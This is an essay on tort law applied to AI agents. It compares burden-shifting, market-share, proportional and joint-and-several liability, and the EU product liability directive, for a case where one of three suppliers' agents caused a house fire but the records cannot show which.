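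Suppose three AI agents from different suppliers, X, Y and Z, control the boiler in someone's house. Each agent sends the boiler an unsafe command because its supplier skipped an obvious safety check. One of the commands starts a fire that does €100,000 of damage, but there is no record of which one. Experts put the probability that X's agent caused the fire at 40%, Y's at 35% and Z's at 25%. The homeowner can't prove a case against any of the suppliers, and so gets nothing. Y is also insolvent and uninsured.

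The rule can also err in the other direction, as the court acknowledged. If the probabilities were 60%, 25% and 15%, X would owe the full €100,000 despite a 40% chance that another supplier caused the fire. These errors don't cancel out over time. In 100 such fires, X would pay €10 million for about €6 million of damage, and Y and Z would pay nothing for the other €4 million.

### Shifting the burden to every suspect

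The best-known exception comes from *Summers v. Tice*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1948. Two hunters shot at a quail in the direction of a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which of the two guns it came from. Each hunter was 50% likely to have fired it, so under the ordinary rule neither would have been liable.

The court instead required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss. The court reasoned that both had been careless towards Summers, that he would otherwise have no remedy, and that defendants are usually better placed to find the evidence. It left the hunters to divide the damages between themselves.

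Under joint and several liability, the homeowner could collect the full €100,000 from X, which could then claim contributions from the others. Y can't pay its €35,000. If the law divides that amount between X and Z in proportion to their own shares, X ends up paying €61,538 and Z €38,462. If it does not, the supplier that pays the homeowner also bears Y's share, so X would recover only €25,000 from Z and bear €75,000 itself.

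Shifting the burden of proof solves a problem of missing evidence, but overdetermination can arise even when everyone knows exactly what happened. For such cases, *Summers* quotes an American rule that lets a jury hold a careless party responsible even if another force would have been enough to cause the harm.

### Paying by market share

The two hunters in *Summers* were the only suspects, and both were in court. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), decided by the Supreme Court of California, concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it. Judith Sindell could not find out which of about 200 companies had made her mother's pills, and only five were involved in the appeal. The company responsible might not have been among them, so the court refused to apply *Summers* unchanged.

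The court created a new rule instead. If Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each maker would owe a share of her damages equal to its share of DES sales, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. One company had already been dismissed from the case after showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

The dissenting judge objected that a company could have to pay even when it very probably had nothing to do with the injury, which is true in any single case. The majority answered that each company's total payments would roughly match the total harm it did. Suppose a company made 10% of the pills and 1,000 women each lost $100,000. Paying each woman $10,000 would cost the company $10 million, which is about what the 100 women injured by its own pills lost.

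Eight years later, in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that each company owes only its own share. The victim therefore bears the shares of companies that are insolvent or missing from the case. The women's lawyers suggested increasing the other companies' shares to cover the gap, but the court refused.

Dividing liability by market share is a poor fit for most AI agents. Every company made DES to the same formula, so sales were a fair guide to harm. But suppose two suppliers each sell half of all boiler agents, and one supplier's agents cause 90 of 100 fires, each doing €100,000 of damage. Each supplier would pay €5 million, although the careless one did €9 million of damage and the careful one €1 million. The rule would make more sense if several firms sold copies of the same model and nobody knew whose copy a victim had used.

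### Paying for the risk

English courts reached a similar result in cases about mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that usually appears decades after the victim breathes in asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed in asbestos at several employers, and nobody could establish scientifically which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let them sue any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased their risk. Lord Bingham pointed out that otherwise an employer could avoid these claims by hiring only people who had already been exposed elsewhere.

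In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords then decided how much each employer should pay. A majority held that an employer liable only for creating a risk should pay only for its share of that risk. This is a form of proportional liability, under which each party pays the loss multiplied by the probability that it was the cause. For the fire, X would pay €40,000 and Z €25,000, and the homeowner would lose the €35,000 that Y can't pay.

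Neither proportional liability nor joint and several liability seems to give a fair result for one of the claims in the case. Mr Patterson had worked for four employers, and two insolvent ones accounted for 83.22% of the period of exposure. His family could recover less than 17% of the damages under proportional liability, while joint and several liability could require a company that was responsible for about 8% of the exposure to pay all of them.

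Less than three months after the judgment, Parliament passed the *Compensation Act 2006*, which made every responsible employer jointly and severally liable for mesothelioma, so a victim can recover full damages from any one of them. Employers can claim contributions from one another, normally based on length of exposure, and the government may arrange compensation for an employer that can't collect because another employer's insurer has failed. The *Mesothelioma Act 2014* added a payment scheme for people who cannot sue any employer or insurer.

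The Act covers only mesothelioma. James Heneghan died of lung cancer after several employers exposed him to asbestos. The Court of Appeal's *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016) records that full damages would have been £175,000 and proportional damages £61,600. As the At Work Partnership explains, his estate got the smaller amount because the Act did not apply. If the same asbestos had given him mesothelioma, the employers would have owed the full amount.

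The exception can also make liability jump sharply once a defendant's share of the risk passes 50%. According to 12KBW's *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks & Others*, a barristers' chambers' commentary on the first trial, a defendant responsible for 51% of the risk can still owe everything under the ordinary rule. On Heneghan's figures, a company with 49% of the risk would owe £85,750 and one with 51% would owe £175,000. A general rule of proportional liability would remove this jump, but victims with strong cases would get less. For example, if X were 60% likely to have caused the fire, it would pay €60,000 instead of €100,000.

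The exception probably would not help the homeowner. The House of Lords required the other possible causes to have worked in the same way as the defendant's. Three unsafe commands to one boiler might qualify, but not if faulty wiring could also have started the fire. In an earlier case, a baby lost a claim over excess oxygen because four other conditions could have caused the same eye disease. AI failures often have different kinds of possible causes too, such as bad data, a broken tool and a careless approval. Lord Rodger also described the exception in *Fairchild* as a response to the limits of science, whereas a log is usually missing because somebody failed to keep it.

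### Who bears the missing €35,000?

The table assumes that market shares match the probabilities, that the asbestos rules apply to the fire, and that solvent suppliers split Y's share in proportion to their own shares.

| Rule | X pays | Z pays | Homeowner receives | Who bears Y's €35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | €0 | €0 | €0 | Homeowner, along with the rest of the loss |
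| Burden on every suspect (*Summers*) | €61,538 | €38,462 | €100,000 | X and Z |
| Market share (*Sindell* and *Brown*) | €40,000 | €25,000 | €65,000 | Homeowner |
| Share of the risk (*Barker*) | €40,000 | €25,000 | €65,000 | Homeowner |
| Increased risk, with joint and several liability (2006 Act) | €61,538 | €38,462 | €100,000 | X and Z |

Under joint and several liability, the homeowner gets paid before anyone has settled whether X's share is 40% or 30%, a practical advantage that the table leaves out. Under proportional liability, each percentage point is worth €1,000, so the homeowner has to dispute the shares with every supplier. Because attribution methods are unreliable, those disputes could be long and expensive.

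### What the new EU directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on defective products and treats software as a product. Liability requires only that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, whether or not anyone was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone developed or supplied it as part of a business.

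The claimant still has the burden of proof, but gets two kinds of help. The first is access to evidence. A claimant who presents "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim" can get a court order requiring the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets.

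The second is a set of presumptions, which the defendant may rebut:

- **Defect:** the court presumes one if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- **Causation:** the court presumes it if the product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question".
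- **Either or both, in hard cases:** the claimant must face "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", despite any disclosure. The claimant must also show that "it is likely" that the product is defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, depending on what the court is to presume.

These presumptions may not help the homeowner. If "likely" means more than 50%, the presumption for hard cases fails against all three suppliers, just as the ordinary rule does. The causation presumption is more promising, because a fire is a typical result of an unsafe command to a boiler. But X could reply that it was 60% likely not to have caused this fire, and Y and Z could say 65% and 75%. If that is enough to rebut the presumption, all three avoid liability. If each must prove that the boiler did not obey its command, all three are liable. The directive doesn't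 specify which standard applies, so the answer may differ between countries.

The provision on several defendants doesn't settle the question either. Under it, two or more businesses liable for the same damage "can be held liable jointly and severally", but the homeowner must first establish that each of them is liable.

The homeowner would be much better off if one company had built all three agents into a home-heating product. Under the European Union directive, a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective component that it integrated or allowed others to integrate. The homeowner could sue that company without identifying the faulty agent. The company would then have to work out which supplier to pursue, and it may have no claim against a small software firm if it gave up that right by contract.

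The directive excludes the loss from the forged payment altogether. Only natural persons can claim under it, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm | Other kinds of harm to a person |
| Damage to property | The defective product itself, a product damaged by a component its maker integrated, and property used only for work |
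| Destroyed or corrupted data | Data used for professional purposes |

The directive lets people recover financial losses that result from covered damage, such as wages lost after an injury. But someone whose agent sent their savings to a fraudster would probably have no claim under it, because no property was damaged.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. A claimant should check that their country has done so, since a directive alone does not create duties between private parties. National laws may also differ on whether a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

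A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it was to set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims that someone's fault led an AI system to cause damage. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the company that paid the forged account must rely on its contracts and national law.

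### Should the last party in the chain pay?

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes a rule for systems of several agents. Under its "Downstream Principle", whoever receives an output and is free to refuse it is responsible for accepting it. If a model suggests something harmful and an agent does it, the agent's side is responsible, and ultimately the agent's owner. By the same reasoning, a tool is responsible for the access it allows.

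This would help the homeowner in the fire case. The boiler's controller accepted an unsafe command, so the homeowner could pursue the controller's maker without proving which agent sent the command. But the last party in the chain is often the user. Burgess gives the user final responsibility for choosing to use the system and argues that terms and conditions can also make the user responsible for using it safely. A homeowner who accepted the terms could therefore have to pay for the fire. The European Union directive prevents this for the claims it covers, because under it a contract can't limit a supplier's liability to the injured person.

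Burgess also suggests that the law could treat agents themselves as responsible when tracing a human is impractical. An agent could pay for the house only if somebody gave it money or insurance, and the law would then have to specify who should provide it.

### Care, records and overcharging

X causes an average of €40,000 of damage per fire (40% of €100,000), so ideally it would spend up to that much per fire on prevention. Proportional liability gives it a reason to do so, while the ordinary rule gives it no reason to spend anything as long as the other two remain under equal suspicion. The economist Steven Shavell made this case for proportional liability in 1985. Under joint and several liability, if Y were insolvent, X would save €61,538 by preventing its share of the fires, so it might overspend on safety or leave the market.

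The extra €21,538 overcharges X because Y is insolvent, but the risk of paying it gives X a useful incentive to check that Y is insured before letting their agents work together. Under proportional liability, the homeowner would have to check instead, and is much less able to do so.

The rules also differ in whether they reward good record-keeping. Suppose X could keep a log that always showed whether the boiler had obeyed its agent. There is a 40% chance that the log would prove X liable for the whole €100,000 and a 60% chance that it would clear X completely.

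| Rule | X's expected payment without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | €0 | €40,000 |
| Proportional liability | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Joint and several liability, Y insolvent | €61,538 | €40,000 |

Under the ordinary rule, keeping the log costs X €40,000 on average, so a supplier concerned only with liability would prefer not to keep one. Under proportional liability, X pays the same on average with or without the log. Under joint and several liability, X benefits from keeping the log because it can help X avoid paying Y's share.

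The directive's disclosure rule only partly corrects this. It penalises a supplier that withholds evidence, but the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a supplier that never kept a log has none to disclose. The presumption that applies when a supplier breaks safety rules could help if one of those rules requires logging. A stronger remedy would be to presume that a supplier caused the harm if it could have kept the decisive record at little expense and did not.

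### Is it fair to charge someone who may not have caused the harm?

At most one of the three suppliers caused the fire, so any rule that makes both X and Z pay will charge at least one supplier that did not cause it. The hunters in *Summers* and the employers in *Fairchild* had all behaved wrongly, even if some of them caused no harm. The objection to charging a party that did not cause the harm is stronger under the directive, because a supplier can be liable for a defect without having been careless.

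One reply is that a supplier who pays too much can recover the excess from the others. That works when the others can pay, but in the hardest cases one of them can't. Parliament evidently recognised this in 2006 when it allowed for compensation where another employer's insurer had failed. The European Union directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable parties are insolvent, but doesn't require them to.

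The Supreme Court of California argued in *Sindell* that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost over their customers, whereas one injury can ruin a victim. The dissent answered that being able to pay is not evidence of fault, and that smaller drug companies might struggle with the premiums. Both points are right, so the availability of insurance justifies making suppliers pay only if there is some other reason to choose them.

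For AI agents, that reason is control of the evidence. The hunters probably knew no more than Summers about whose pellet hit him, and the drug companies had no records of who took their pills. But X, Y and Z decided what their agents would record, and could have agreed on a shared log before connecting them to the boiler. It is fairer for them to bear the risk that the cause cannot be proved than for a homeowner who had no say in what was recorded.

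The same argument applies to H in the forged-payment case. H approved the payment but designed neither the approval screen nor the logs, and may have no access to them after leaving the company. If the law makes suspects disprove causation, it should therefore do so only for the firms that built and ran the system. Anyone bringing a claim against H should still have to prove that H caused the harm.
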